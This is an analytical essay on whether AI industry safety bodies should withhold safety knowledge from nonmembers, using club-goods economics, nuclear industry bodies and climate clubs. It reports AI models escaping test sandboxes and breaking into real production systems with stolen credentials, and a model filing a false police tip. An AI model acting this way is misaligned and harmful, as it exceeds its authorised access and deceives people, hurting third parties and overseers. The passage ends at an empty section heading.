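# Does withholding AI safety information from nonmembers make the world less safe?

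## Safety knowledge, membership bodies and the question of exclusion

Companies that build AI systems learn from research and accidents how those systems go wrong. Some pool what they learn in bodies open only to members. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. In testimony in June 2026, its executive director listed six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Under a March 2025 agreement, the members tell one another about flaws in their models, attacks on them and dangerous capabilities.

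Suppose one of the Forum's six members finds a jailbreak, a piece of text that gets a model past its safeguards, and this one makes the model help with producing a pathogen. The finder shares it with the other five, and within days all six have repaired their models. Then an engineer at one of them tries the same text on the model of a seventh company, which is not a member, and it works there too. The seventh company doesn't know about the flaw. The members can warn it with a single email, or they can keep quiet because they think a company that wants such warnings should join and share the work.

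The case is invented but plausible. The Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* of February 2026 that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and whole repositories of jailbreaks. It also announced that it would try voluntary sharing with nonmember companies, starting with other developers of frontier (the most capable) models.

The jailbreak is a piece of safety knowledge, meaning information that helps a developer make or keep an AI system safe. Keeping quiet about it would be exclusion, which means denying nonmembers a benefit to give them a reason to join. A nonmember is any developer outside the body, whether it declined to join, the body rejected it or the law bars it. Those situations are very different. To meet the first membership criterion in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025), a firm must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources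 to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. A small laboratory that can't meet this criterion may want to join, but withholding safety information from it won't make it eligible.

### Private, public and club goods

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. The entry *Public Goods* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea of rivalry to Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described a "collective consumption good" that each person can enjoy without reducing anyone else's enjoyment. Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959.

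Rice is a private good. It is rival because Sally can't eat the rice that Bob eats, and excludable because Bob can keep his rice from her. A streetlight is a public good because many people can use it at once and it is impractical to stop anyone from using it. If Bob pays for a light outside his house, it also lights Sally's path.

Samuelson's scheme had only these two classes, the purely private and the purely public. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, Buchanan (1965) set out to fill what he called the "awesome Samuelson gap" between them, using the example of a swimming pool. Few families can justify the cost of a pool alone, but a group can share one and keep everyone else out. Each new member lowers everyone's dues but makes the pool more crowded. Buchanan argued that the club should grow until, for a given member, the loss from added crowding equals the saving in dues. If the pool costs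 $12,000 a year, going from ten families to eleven saves each family about $109, which is probably worth the extra crowding. Going from thirty to thirty-one saves each about $13, which may not be.

Later definitions of a club good, including the encyclopedia's, mostly leave out crowding. In this wider sense, a club good is one that many people can use at once but from which its owner can exclude nonmembers, as a cinema excludes people without tickets. The difference matters for safety knowledge because crowding was Buchanan's reason for limiting membership. Without crowding, each new member only lowers the dues, so no finite club is ever big enough. As he put it, "The all-inclusive club remains too small." A later chapter, *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, concludes that once a pure public good exists, serving one more person costs nothing, and excluding anybody is inefficient.

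So any good argument for keeping safety knowledge from nonmembers has to be about who will produce that knowledge, not about crowding.

### Free riders and spillover harm

A free rider benefits from a shared effort without contributing to it. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Sally pays for it alone, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100. Bob therefore does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she pays, he gains 100 instead of 25, and if she doesn't, he breaks even instead of losing 50. Sally reasons the same way, so they end up with no station, though both wanted one.

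Now suppose the station scrambles its signal so that only payers can hear it. If Sally pays and Bob refuses, Bob gets 0 instead of 100, so he does better by paying his half and gaining 25. Exclusion removes the free ride and makes joint payment an arrangement that neither wants to leave. It doesn't guarantee that the station gets funded, because Bob will still hold back if he expects Sally to.

Bob hurts only himself by going without a radio, but an unsafe AI developer can hurt others. In economics, an externality is an effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it, such as pollution. The kind that matters here is spillover harm, which is damage to others from one developer's failure. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how far its models could go in carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to be isolated, but, as Asianet Newsable reported in *OpenAI,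 Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, they exploited an unknown vulnerability to reach the internet and used stolen credentials to get into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others.

The same goes for the seventh company in the opening case. If its unrepaired model helps someone make a pathogen, people who aren't its customers may fall ill, including employees of the six firms that kept quiet.

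### Why knowledge can be a club good at all

Knowledge is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, a paper on why economies grow, gave the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive and then builds a factory to make it. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and a second set of workers, but it can reuse the design. Similarly, however much work a safety technique took to develop, a second developer can use it without reducing the first developer's ability to do so.

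Romer treated excludability as a product of both technology and law. He gave the example of computer code, which an owner can protect by encryption or a legal ban on copying. Analogue radio was once a textbook public good, but digital broadcasting made it possible to exclude listeners. In a later note, *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years*, Romer described rivalry as a claim about what production makes possible, while excludability "depends on a policy choice about rules." He added that private interests invest in increasing excludability, often benefiting themselves while harming society.

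A safety body's rules for excluding nonmembers are the terms of its membership agreement, and its technology for excluding them is mostly secrecy. The jailbreak in the opening case is a club good as long as the six firms keep it to themselves. If one engineer posts it online, it quickly becomes a public good, and the members cannot vote to make it secret again. Within that limit, a body decides how much to withhold from nonmembers.

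However, a nonmember may miss a warning because lawyers haven't cleared it for sharing, rather than because anyone chose to exclude the nonmember. Competing firms that swap information have to worry about antitrust law and trade secrets, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and protections so that developers will share more.

### Five kinds of safety knowledge

The term "safety knowledge", used so far as if it meant one thing, covers at least five kinds of knowledge, and the right answer about exclusion may differ for each.

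General methods are techniques that make many different systems safer, such as training a second model to check the first one's answers for weapons instructions. They are the kind of safety knowledge closest to Romer's design, because a researcher can write a method down and a competent stranger can then use it.

Safety information also includes reports of failures and near misses. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a minor case in which Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam and never reached the police. Another developer that lets agents act on random web pages would want to know about this. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence that such reports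 are useful. News of it prompted a review at Anthropic, which found three other cases in which Claude models had got out of misconfigured test environments and into real systems without authorisation. That news was public, so nonmembers of the Forum had access to it too.

Free riding is a particular problem here because every developer would like to read about the others' failures without disclosing its own. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that present rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent investigators look into them, or that the industry learns from them. A body can encourage frankness by promising to keep confidential who reported what. People easily confuse this confidentiality with exclusion, but a body can remove the name from a report and still send it to every developer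 in the world.

Specific weaknesses in safeguards include the one in the opening case, where a particular text gets a forbidden answer from a particular model. Attackers can use such information as readily as defenders until the developer fixes the flaw, after which it is much less valuable to both. Something like Buchanan's crowding does apply here, because each additional recipient could leak the jailbreak. But telling one affected developer presumably adds little risk compared with telling everyone, so a body's decision not to publish a jailbreak doesn't justify hiding it from the seventh company.

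Test sets and hazardous evaluation material include questions for measuring whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The Forum reported that its members had used their agreement to develop evaluation datasets for cyber and biological risks, and it plans to share some tools that it considers too sensitive to release publicly. Such material can contain dangerous information. Also, once the questions and answers get into a model's training data, a good score is no longer strong evidence of what the model can do.

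The last kind is tacit know-how, which people pick up by working together and find hard to write down. An investigator who has spent months reading the activity logs of misbehaving agents learns which oddities matter, and only some of that will go into a manual. Romer's paper also contrasts a design, which is non-rival, with the ability to add, which is rival because it belongs to a person who cannot be in two places at once. Teaching a second person to add takes as much effort as teaching the first. Similarly, an expert who spends a week with a nonmember is not spending it with a member. So tacit know-how is the one kind for which scarcity alone can justify putting members first, as it does for a pool club.

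### Two positions

The model for a safety body of this sort comes from nuclear power. US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO circulates reports of operating failures and runs peer reviews, in which experts from other plants inspect a plant's safety practices. Both are part of a membership that also carries obligations. Operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. WANO does similar work internationally, and its members run nearly all of the world's commercial power reactors.

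Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a second AI industry body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set safety standards without government oversight. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as CNA reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and who gets to take part.

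The case for exclusion is that sharing warnings is the smaller part of what a safety body does. Members also accept common standards, allow inspections and admit their failures, and these obligations do more for safety than any single piece of information. A developer that can get the warnings without joining will avoid the obligations. Each one that does so gives members less reason to keep doing research and disclosing failures, until the body has little left to share. On this view, withholding knowledge does some harm now but later leads to fewer developers outside the body and more shared knowledge.

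The case against withholding is that safety information is free to copy, while a disaster at an uninformed developer can hurt people anywhere. A pool club that excludes a neighbour leaves its members no worse off, but if six developers don't tell a seventh about a known flaw in its system, they remain in danger themselves, as do many people who had no say in who joined. Pressure to join also has no effect on a developer that is too small to join or whose government forbids it, so withholding information from it adds to the public's risk without gaining the body a member.

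Both sides can accept all of the economics above. They disagree about how many developers would join because of exclusion, and how much more dangerous nonmembers would be in the meantime.

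## The argument for making exclusion costly, and the nuclear evidence for it

Exclusion only works as an incentive if it hurts. A nonmember that gets on perfectly well without a body's safety knowledge has no more reason to join than it had before. So supporters of exclusion have to accept that it will cost nonmembers something, and then argue that the result is worth it. Their argument has four premises:

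1. Members take on duties, such as accepting inspections and reporting their own failures, that make accidents less likely.
2. Many firms won't take on those duties unless they get something for themselves in return.
3. Safety information can be that something, but only if firms outside the body can't get it.
4. The firms that join to get the information reduce total risk by more than the uninformed firms outside add to it.

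If any of these claims is false, the argument fails. A critic can agree that the duties help and that firms want something in return, but still think safety information is the wrong thing to offer them.

AI's industry bodies are too new to provide much evidence on this. Nuclear power has had such a body since 1979, so INPO and WANO are the best place to look.

### The theory behind it

The idea that firms need a private reward comes from the American economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that the members of a large group will usually fail to contribute to something that benefits them all. This is the problem of Bob, Sally and the radio station, with thousands of people in Bob's position. Olson thought a large group needs selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't.

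One of his examples was the American Medical Association. Its lobbying helped every doctor in the country, so it gave no individual doctor a reason to pay dues. In his account, doctors paid dues to get private benefits, including medical journals and help with malpractice suits. In a nuclear safety body, the lower chance of an industry-wrecking accident corresponds to the lobbying, and the members-only database corresponds to the journals.

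Olson made an exception for small groups. A group may not need selective incentives if one member gains enough from the common good to provide it alone, or if the group has so few members that each notices when another stops contributing. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, and they already share jailbreaks with each other, so the exception may apply to them. It probably doesn't apply to the many smaller developers that a safety body would want to recruit. Olson expected small members in particular to leave the work to the large ones.

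The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash later combined Olson's idea with Buchanan's clubs to explain why companies join voluntary environmental programmes. In their theory, a programme has to persuade firms to join by offering a benefit that nonmembers can't have, and then stop members from shirking. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), they tested the theory on ISO 14001, an international standard under which outside auditors certify a firm's system for managing its effects on the environment. Using data on more than 3,700 American facilities, they found that joining improved a facility's compliance with government regulations.

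This is decent evidence that a voluntary club can change what firms do. However, the benefit that Potoski and Prakash credited was reputation, since only a certified firm can show customers and regulators a certificate. Refusing a factory the certificate doesn't make its chimneys dirtier, whereas refusing a reactor operator a report about a faulty valve might well make its reactor more dangerous. So the study supports excluding outsiders from certification, but it gives much less support to excluding them from safety knowledge, where the argument depends much more on the fourth premise.

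### What nuclear operators get and what they owe

Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, said in a late 2022 interview for World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that once an operator joins and pays the fee, "you get free access to all this information". He meant a database of things that have gone wrong at member plants, many of them ordinary component failures. It held 16,420 event reports at the end of 2014, and members had sent in 2,352 of them that year, according to WANO's *2014 Year-End Highlights Report*. WANO's staff write up the most important events separately and produce briefing sheets for workers to read just before a job. On its website, WANO also promises members a peer review every four years and help with particular problems.

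INPO makes a similar offer. Its *Member Services* page advertises "exclusive access to resources, events, and forums" and what it calls the industry's largest repository of operating experience data. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, an interview by Gallier (2026), Place, an executive vice president at INPO, explained how members use the data. Staff at Oconee, a plant with three reactors, can compare the three with one another, and the company's head office staff can compare their whole fleet with the rest of the industry.

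In return, INPO's members agree to implement its standards and share what they learn. They send it data on everything from single components to a plant's monthly power output. When INPO's reviewers find a serious gap, they document it and its causes, and work with the plant until the plant has acted. A WANO review team has 15 or 20 people and stays for two or three weeks. Ho Nieh, who chairs the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

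WANO's members also write the event reports. An operator outside WANO would lose access to the 16,420 reports, and the members would lose whatever that operator could have told them. A supporter of exclusion sees this as a reason to push hard for operators to join, but if an operator still stays out, both sides know less.

### Whether the duties make plants safer

Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and Camacho notes that the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding. He also cites 1998 modelling from MIT that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The US industry is "an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation", according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI that uses nuclear power as a comparison.

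The record is good, but it's hard to say how much of it is due to INPO. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island while INPO was setting up its inspections. Because every utility joined, there are no American plants outside INPO to use as a control group.

WANO's record fits the argument less well. The Tokyo Electric Power Company was a member in 2011, when three of its reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi. WANO began grading its members' plants only after the accident. Its board approved the policy in September 2014, and its leaders called it a "cultural shift". They also planned to review every reactor once every four years, instead of the earlier target of once every six.

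WANO had been sharing experience among its members since 1989, but the tougher inspections came 25 years later, after a disaster prompted them. This matters for the argument about exclusion because it shows that a body can offer a valuable reward and still not ask very much of its members in return.

### Whether operators need a private reward

Engkvist said that operators cooperate, even though they compete in electricity markets, because a serious accident anywhere affects all of them. This makes them "hostages of each other", and it has nothing to do with private rewards. Before Fukushima, he helped manage a fleet of Swedish and German reactors, and his company was about to sign contracts to extend the lives of the German ones. The accident changed those plans overnight.

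Olson would not have expected this fear to be enough, since an operator can free-ride on the others' inspections. But nuclear operators also get private benefits from membership. Place told Camacho that recovering a plant after even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so an operator that learns how to avoid one saves its own money. Insurers also consider INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

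The best recent evidence comes from American start-ups that want to build new kinds of reactor. An accident at someone else's plant could ruin them, so they have the same interest in everyone's safety as the utilities do. Yet in April 2026 Camacho found that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme that was also in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, said that businesses question anything that doesn't directly contribute to their profits, and that newcomers are especially likely to see INPO as more red tape.

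So Olson seems to have been right about the newcomers. A common interest in avoiding accidents did not bring most of them in.

### Whether information is what brings them in

A members-only database did not get the companies to join either, which counts against the argument for exclusion. INPO already reserves its best material for members and participants, yet eight of the nine companies were outside the supplier programme.

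Some of them already have part of the knowledge. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to the start-up Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. In the meantime, he said, the company would "continue using best practices from INPO and other reliable industry sources".

There are several such sources. The NRC publishes its inspection reports and its licensee event reports, in which operators describe failures at their plants. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* lists both among the records that anyone can read online. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes the findings of its visiting safety teams. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency also run an international reporting system for plant incidents, in which governments take part, usually through their regulators. The full reports are not public, but the two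 agencies publish summaries every few years.

A company outside INPO and WANO therefore starts with a good deal of information. It lacks the detail, the comparisons between plants, and the material that no regulator collects. Place gave the example of corporate performance, which INPO examines and the NRC typically doesn't. The missing information may be very valuable, but lacking it is a smaller penalty than having no safety information at all.

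The start-ups are an imperfect test because many have designs but no plant, so a report about a failing pump is of little use to them. They may want the database more once they have something to run. That could be soon for some developers, since five reactor designs went critical (began to sustain a chain reaction) between June and early November 2026, according to POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026). INPO's supplier programme also does better outside the pilot group. In April it had 11 reactor vendors, and INPO had signed nondisclosure agreements with another seven companies.

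In July 2026 TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO as a full operating member, as reported in Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). It had received its construction permit in March and started building in April.

TerraPower had other reasons to join INPO, so nobody can tell how much difference the members-only data made, though a supporter of exclusion might count the case as a success. The company was already in the supplier programme. It plans to apply for its operating licence under rules that require approved staff training, and INPO runs the industry's accreditation of that training. According to INPO, every organisation with a licence to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had been a member continuously, so TerraPower would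 have been the first to stay out.

### Confidentiality and exclusion

WANO's chief executives defend keeping most of its findings secret as a way to help operators speak openly about their weaknesses. They don't mention giving anyone a reason to join, though the secrecy looks like exclusion from the outside. Engkvist said that operators have to be able to discuss their own weaknesses without the discussion becoming public at home or prompting regulators to interfere. His predecessor Peter Prozesky likewise said in 2017, in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, that people at the plants would be less open about their weaknesses if findings got out. He added that WANO's reviewers can write much more bluntly when they know that the plant's neighbours won't read the result.

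These are arguments for confidentiality, which encourages frank reports by limiting them to readers who will keep quiet. Exclusion meant to recruit members needs a different rule, one that limits the reports to readers who have joined.

WANO relies more on confidentiality than Engkvist's remark about fees suggests. Each member signs a confidentiality agreement, and Prozesky said that a third party with a legitimate reason to see the information can have access if it signs one too. Under that rule, an outsider has to keep the information confidential but doesn't have to become a member.

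WANO's governors argued for a long time after Fukushima about whether to publish their reviews, as the IAEA does. They decided to be open about how WANO works but keep its findings private. In 2014 WANO approved an "open distribution" category for some of its documents. The stated purpose was to promote non-sensitive information and raise WANO's public profile, and its leaders stressed that they were still obliged to protect members' sensitive information. The decision did not open the event database to outsiders. Still, WANO sorted documents under the new category by how sensitive they were, a test that a body can apply without asking who has paid.

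A supporter of exclusion could answer that confidentiality needs a boundary somewhere, and that membership is the easiest to police. Every extra reader might leak, and a member that talks has more to lose than an outsider that breaks a nondisclosure agreement. That seems right for a frank review of a named plant, but it's a poor reason to withhold the fact that a certain model of valve tends to stick open, which WANO could send out without naming the plant.

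### A threat that nobody has carried out

WANO has hardly any nonmembers to exclude. Engkvist said that all commercial operators of nuclear power are members, and the IAEA's *Operators* page likewise says that every organisation running a nuclear power plant belongs to WANO. An operator that left would lose access to the database, but going by WANO's and the IAEA's accounts, none has left and kept running reactors without it. Nuclear power therefore offers almost no direct evidence of the harm exclusion does.

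The reply is that a threat that works never has to be carried out. If operators join because they are unwilling to run a reactor without the database, full membership shows that the threat worked, and exclusion does almost no harm because nobody is excluded.

That may be true, but full membership doesn't prove it. Operators may have joined because of their insurers, their regulators or their memories of Chernobyl, and might have joined a body with an open database just as readily. To find out which explanation is right, one would need to look at what happened to operators that a body had refused or expelled, or that had let their membership lapse.

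The known departures provide little evidence. WANO's report for 2014 records that the Italian energy company Enel and the firm Black and McDonald ended their memberships that year. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group left because it had merged with Exelon, another member, and several German utilities replaced their separate memberships with a joint one. The report mentions no expulsions, and the number of working reactors in WANO rose over the same period.

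WANO kept the Russian operator as a member after Russia invaded Ukraine, although the invasion gave it an obvious occasion to exclude one. On 31 March 2022 its board agreed to move Energoatom, Ukraine's operator, from the Moscow regional centre to the Paris one, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). Engkvist kept in regular contact with both companies. That October, with the Zaporizhzhia plant in a war zone, the board resolved to ensure that "no member nuclear power station becomes isolated from the industry", according to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*.

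INPO provides one case of real exclusion, though a mild one. It used to run an international forum that left out operators from Russia and the former Soviet bloc, "for obvious reasons", Prozesky said. When WANO took over the forum, it opened the meetings to everybody, and he expected "a much better product as a result". INPO's international members also had access to reports on events at American plants, but Prozesky said WANO picked up 95% of those, so operators that belonged only to WANO missed very little.

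The better evidence of the harm a plant can suffer without a warning predates both bodies. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, wanted the company to send clearer instructions to its other customers. The company still hadn't done so eighteen months later, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the operators there made the same mistake. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter set up to investigate the accident, described these events in its 1979 report.

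Nobody withheld that warning to win members, but a plant that misses a warning is in as much danger whether the cause is a membership rule or a neglected memo. A single case can't establish the average harm from missing a report, and most of the thousands of reports in WANO's database must matter far less than this one would have. But the case does show that missing a report can occasionally lead to the loss of a reactor.

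The threat is also hard to believe. If nuclear operators really are hostages of one another, then cutting off a badly run plant endangers the members who do the cutting. The plant's owner knows this and can expect them to pass on anything urgent whether or not he joins. INPO's treatment of newcomers fits this expectation. Place told Gallier that INPO was already engaging with companies outside its programmes, and that a serious event at any plant, "new entrants included", creates challenges for the whole industry. That is a very good reason to help nonmembers, but it also gives them reason to expect help without joining. In general, the more spillover harm an accident causes, the less credible it is that members will keep quiet about a danger they can see.

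INPO can punish members without excluding them. In the most dramatic example, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damning information to the NRC. This kind of sanction deals with the shirking that worried Potoski and Prakash without cutting anyone off from safety information.

### What carries over to AI

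Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. They conclude that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI because these initiatives draw on firms' own expertise and resources. They make five recommendations to industry consortia and two to national regulators.

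That conclusion supports the first premise, that a body of this sort can lower risk, but it doesn't settle whether the body should withhold anything. Someone could accept it and still want the Frontier Model Forum to send every warning to every developer.

The nuclear comparison is strongest on shared reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that many experts think frontier AI faces rare, catastrophic risks like Three Mile Island, which would damage the whole industry's reputation. If so, AI developers, like nuclear operators, depend on each other to avoid accidents. This gives them a reason both to form a safety body and not to withhold safety information from nonmembers.

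The nuclear comparison is weakest on who is outside the group. In the United States a company can't run a commercial reactor without a licence, and by the time it has one, it is under pressure from the regulator, insurers and decades of custom to join INPO. An AI company can train and release a model without anything like a reactor licence. WANO could keep a members-only database with little harm to outsiders' safety because practically every operator was a member. Capable AI developers in several countries are outside the Frontier Model Forum. If the Forum adopted WANO's rule tomorrow, those developers would start missing warnings at once and would join later, if at all.

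## A test for when exclusion lowers total risk

The last premise of the argument for exclusion is that the firms that join lower total risk by more than the uninformed firms outside raise it. Evidence from nuclear power can't settle whether this is true, because practically every operator is a member, but simple arithmetic can show how many firms would have to join. The model below was made for this report, and its numbers are invented. They show how the answer changes with the assumptions and aren't estimates of any real developer's risk.

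### The condition

Take a group of developers outside a safety body. Each causes some expected harm per year, which means the damage from its possible accidents and misuse, weighted by how likely they are, no matter who suffers it. Call this harm:

- h0 if the developer stays outside and doesn't get the body's safety knowledge
- h1 if it stays outside but does get the knowledge
- h2 if it joins, and so has both the knowledge and the duties of membership

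Normally h0 is the largest and h2 the smallest. Let a be the share of developers that join if the body gives its knowledge to everyone, and b the share that join if only members get it.

Exclusion makes no difference to the share a, who join either way. It brings in a further share, b − a. Under open sharing these developers would have had the knowledge anyway, so joining only adds the duties, and each one's harm falls from h1 to h2. The remaining share, 1 − b, stay out under both policies, and exclusion raises the harm from each of them from h1 to h0. Exclusion is therefore safer only if

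(b − a)(h1 − h2) > (1 − b)(h0 − h1)

Exclusion lowers total risk only if the reduction in risk from the extra members is greater than the increase from the remaining outsiders. The reduction is the number of extra members times how much the duties of membership lower each one's risk, and the increase is the number of remaining outsiders times how much the missing knowledge raises each one's risk.

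Rearranging gives a version that is easier to use:

(b − a) / (1 − a) > (h0 − h1) / (h0 − h2)

Holdouts are the developers that would stay out under open sharing. The left side is the fraction of holdouts that exclusion persuades to join. The right side is the fraction of membership's total safety benefit that comes from the knowledge alone. If knowledge provides half the benefit, exclusion has to persuade more than half of the holdouts. If knowledge provides a tenth and the duties provide the rest, persuading slightly more than a tenth is enough.

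For exclusion to lower total risk, the knowledge must be valuable enough that firms will join to get it. But the more it improves safety, the more firms have to join to make up for those that go without it. Exclusion can avoid this problem if it is limited to knowledge that is worth a lot to a firm but has little effect on anyone else's safety, such as how to prevent an expensive but harmless shutdown.

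### Ten developers

Suppose there are ten outside developers, four of whom join under open sharing, and that h0 = 10, h1 = 7 and h2 = 4. Knowledge reduces harm from 10 to 7, and the duties of membership reduce it from 7 to 4, so knowledge provides half of the benefit of membership.

| Policy | Developers that join | Harm from those that join | Harm from those that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
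| Open sharing | 4 | 16 | 42 | 58 |
| Exclusion | 8 | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| Exclusion | 7 | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| Exclusion | 5 | 20 | 50 | 70 |

Exclusion breaks even with open sharing at 70% membership, when it leads three of the six holdouts to join. If four join, the world is a little safer, but if only one joins, total harm rises by about a fifth. A body that judged the policy by its membership would count that last case as a success, because five developers joined instead of four.

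### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose four of the ten developers can't join, whatever the body does. If exclusion brings in the other six, total harm is 64, against 58 under open sharing, so exclusion does more harm than open sharing even when it recruits every developer it can. It would do less harm only if fewer than two of the six would have joined under open sharing.

The body could do better by sharing its knowledge with the four that can't join and withholding it only from the six that can. If all six then join, and the four don't pass anything on, total harm is 52. But if even one of the six refuses, the total goes back up to 58.

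Leakage, the share of members' safety knowledge that reaches nonmembers despite the rules, makes exclusion less harmful. If half the knowledge leaks, and half the knowledge does half the good, an excluded developer causes harm of 8.5 instead of 10, and break-even falls from 70% to 60%. But a developer that can get half the knowledge without joining also has less reason to join. Suppose exclusion would raise the number of members from four to eight without leakage, but attracts only half as many extra members when half the knowledge leaks. Then six join, and total harm is 58, the same as under open sharing.

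Openness could also make members report fewer of their failures, as supporters of exclusion fear, leaving everyone who relies on the reports knowing less. Suppose that this raises h1 to 8 and h2 to 5 under open sharing, while the figures under exclusion stay the same. The inequality above no longer applies, because it assumes that h1 and h2 are the same under both policies, so the totals have to be compared directly. Open sharing now gives 68, more than the 64 under exclusion with 60% joining. Without the drop in reporting, open sharing would have given 58.

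This change strengthens the case for exclusion more than the others do, and a body can influence it. Confidentiality may be enough to keep members writing if they fear embarrassment or lawsuits, but it won't help if they object to free riders.

Finally, some knowledge could make outsiders more dangerous. Dual-use knowledge improves safety but also helps people build more capable systems or attack existing ones. If the added danger is larger than the safety benefit, h1 is above h0, and withholding is right even if it recruits no members. With h1 = 11 and four developers joining either way, total risk is 82 under open sharing and 76 under exclusion. The reason for secrecy here is that the knowledge itself is dangerous, so it applies to careless members as much as to careless outsiders.

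### Why a tariff is different

Climate economists have studied free riding for decades, because a country pays for its own emission cuts while everyone shares the benefit. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge a flat tariff on all imports from nonmembers.

He tested the idea in a model of 15 countries and regions. Without a tariff, none of them joined. In one example, the United States is deciding whether to join a club that already includes the other high-income countries. Joining leaves it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off if there is a 4% tariff, partly because it avoids the tariff and partly because it can charge the tariff to others.

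This is weaker support for penalizing nonmembers than it looks, because in Nordhaus's model the tariff doesn't make an outsider pollute more. A country outside the club sets whatever carbon price suits it, with or without a tariff. So h0 equals h1, the right side of the inequality above is zero, and every extra member is a gain for the climate. The tariff causes some losses by reducing trade, but they were tiny in the cases Nordhaus reported. With a 1% tariff and a $25 carbon price, they came to $0.4 billion a year, against gains of $34 billion.

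Withholding safety knowledge from nonmembers increases the harm the body exists to prevent, just as a climate club would if it punished outsiders by making them burn more coal.

Nordhaus drew a related distinction between external penalties, which come from another relationship, such as trade, and internal ones, which use what the members are trying to provide. He argued that internal penalties work badly in large groups because they "punish the punishers". A small tariff, by contrast, benefits the country that charges it. Withheld safety knowledge is an internal penalty, and a certificate that helps a firm win customers is closer to an external one. *Political enablers of ambitious climate policies*, a review, lists external rewards such as preferential trade agreements and financial support alongside shared technology.

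Nordhaus's results depend on the generous assumptions that nonmembers don't retaliate and that countries amend trade law to permit the tariffs. He presented the club as an extended example, not a specific treaty proposal. The closest real example is the European Union's carbon border levy. *How to navigate the EU’s CBAM trilemma* says that EU institutions regard the levy partly as a way to get other countries to adopt equally strict policies. But the levy is based on the carbon in imported goods, and Nordhaus found that duties of this type do little to get countries to join the club.

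He also found that when the club demanded a carbon price of $100, most countries preferred paying the tariff to joining, except at the highest tariff rates. At middling rates, the world's average carbon price was lower than when the club asked for $50. A safety body probably faces the same tradeoff, because stricter duties lower h2 but also reduce the number of firms willing to accept them.

### When the reward is technology

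Some of this research studies clean technology, a reward much more like safety knowledge. *Luring others into climate action* (Bosetti, Heugues and Tavoni, 2017) reports an experiment in which some players could form a coalition and invest early in clean technology, while others moved second. All players would suffer a catastrophic loss if their combined effort was too small. A large coalition was more likely when its members kept the benefits of their investment to themselves. When the benefits spilled over, members could persuade outsiders to adopt the technology too.

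In the experiment, exclusion helped recruitment and openness helped outsiders do their part, which are the two sides of the inequality. According to a policy summary of *Luring others into climate action*, openness reduced the number of countries joining by 40%, but when the technology brings only modest returns, all countries are better off if outsiders share in them.

The 40% figure may not hold for AI developers, but it gives a sense of scale. If openness reduced a safety body's recruits by the same proportion, 40% of developers joining under open sharing would correspond to about 67% joining under exclusion. In the ten-developer example, that is just short of break-even.

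### Time, existing members and unequal developers

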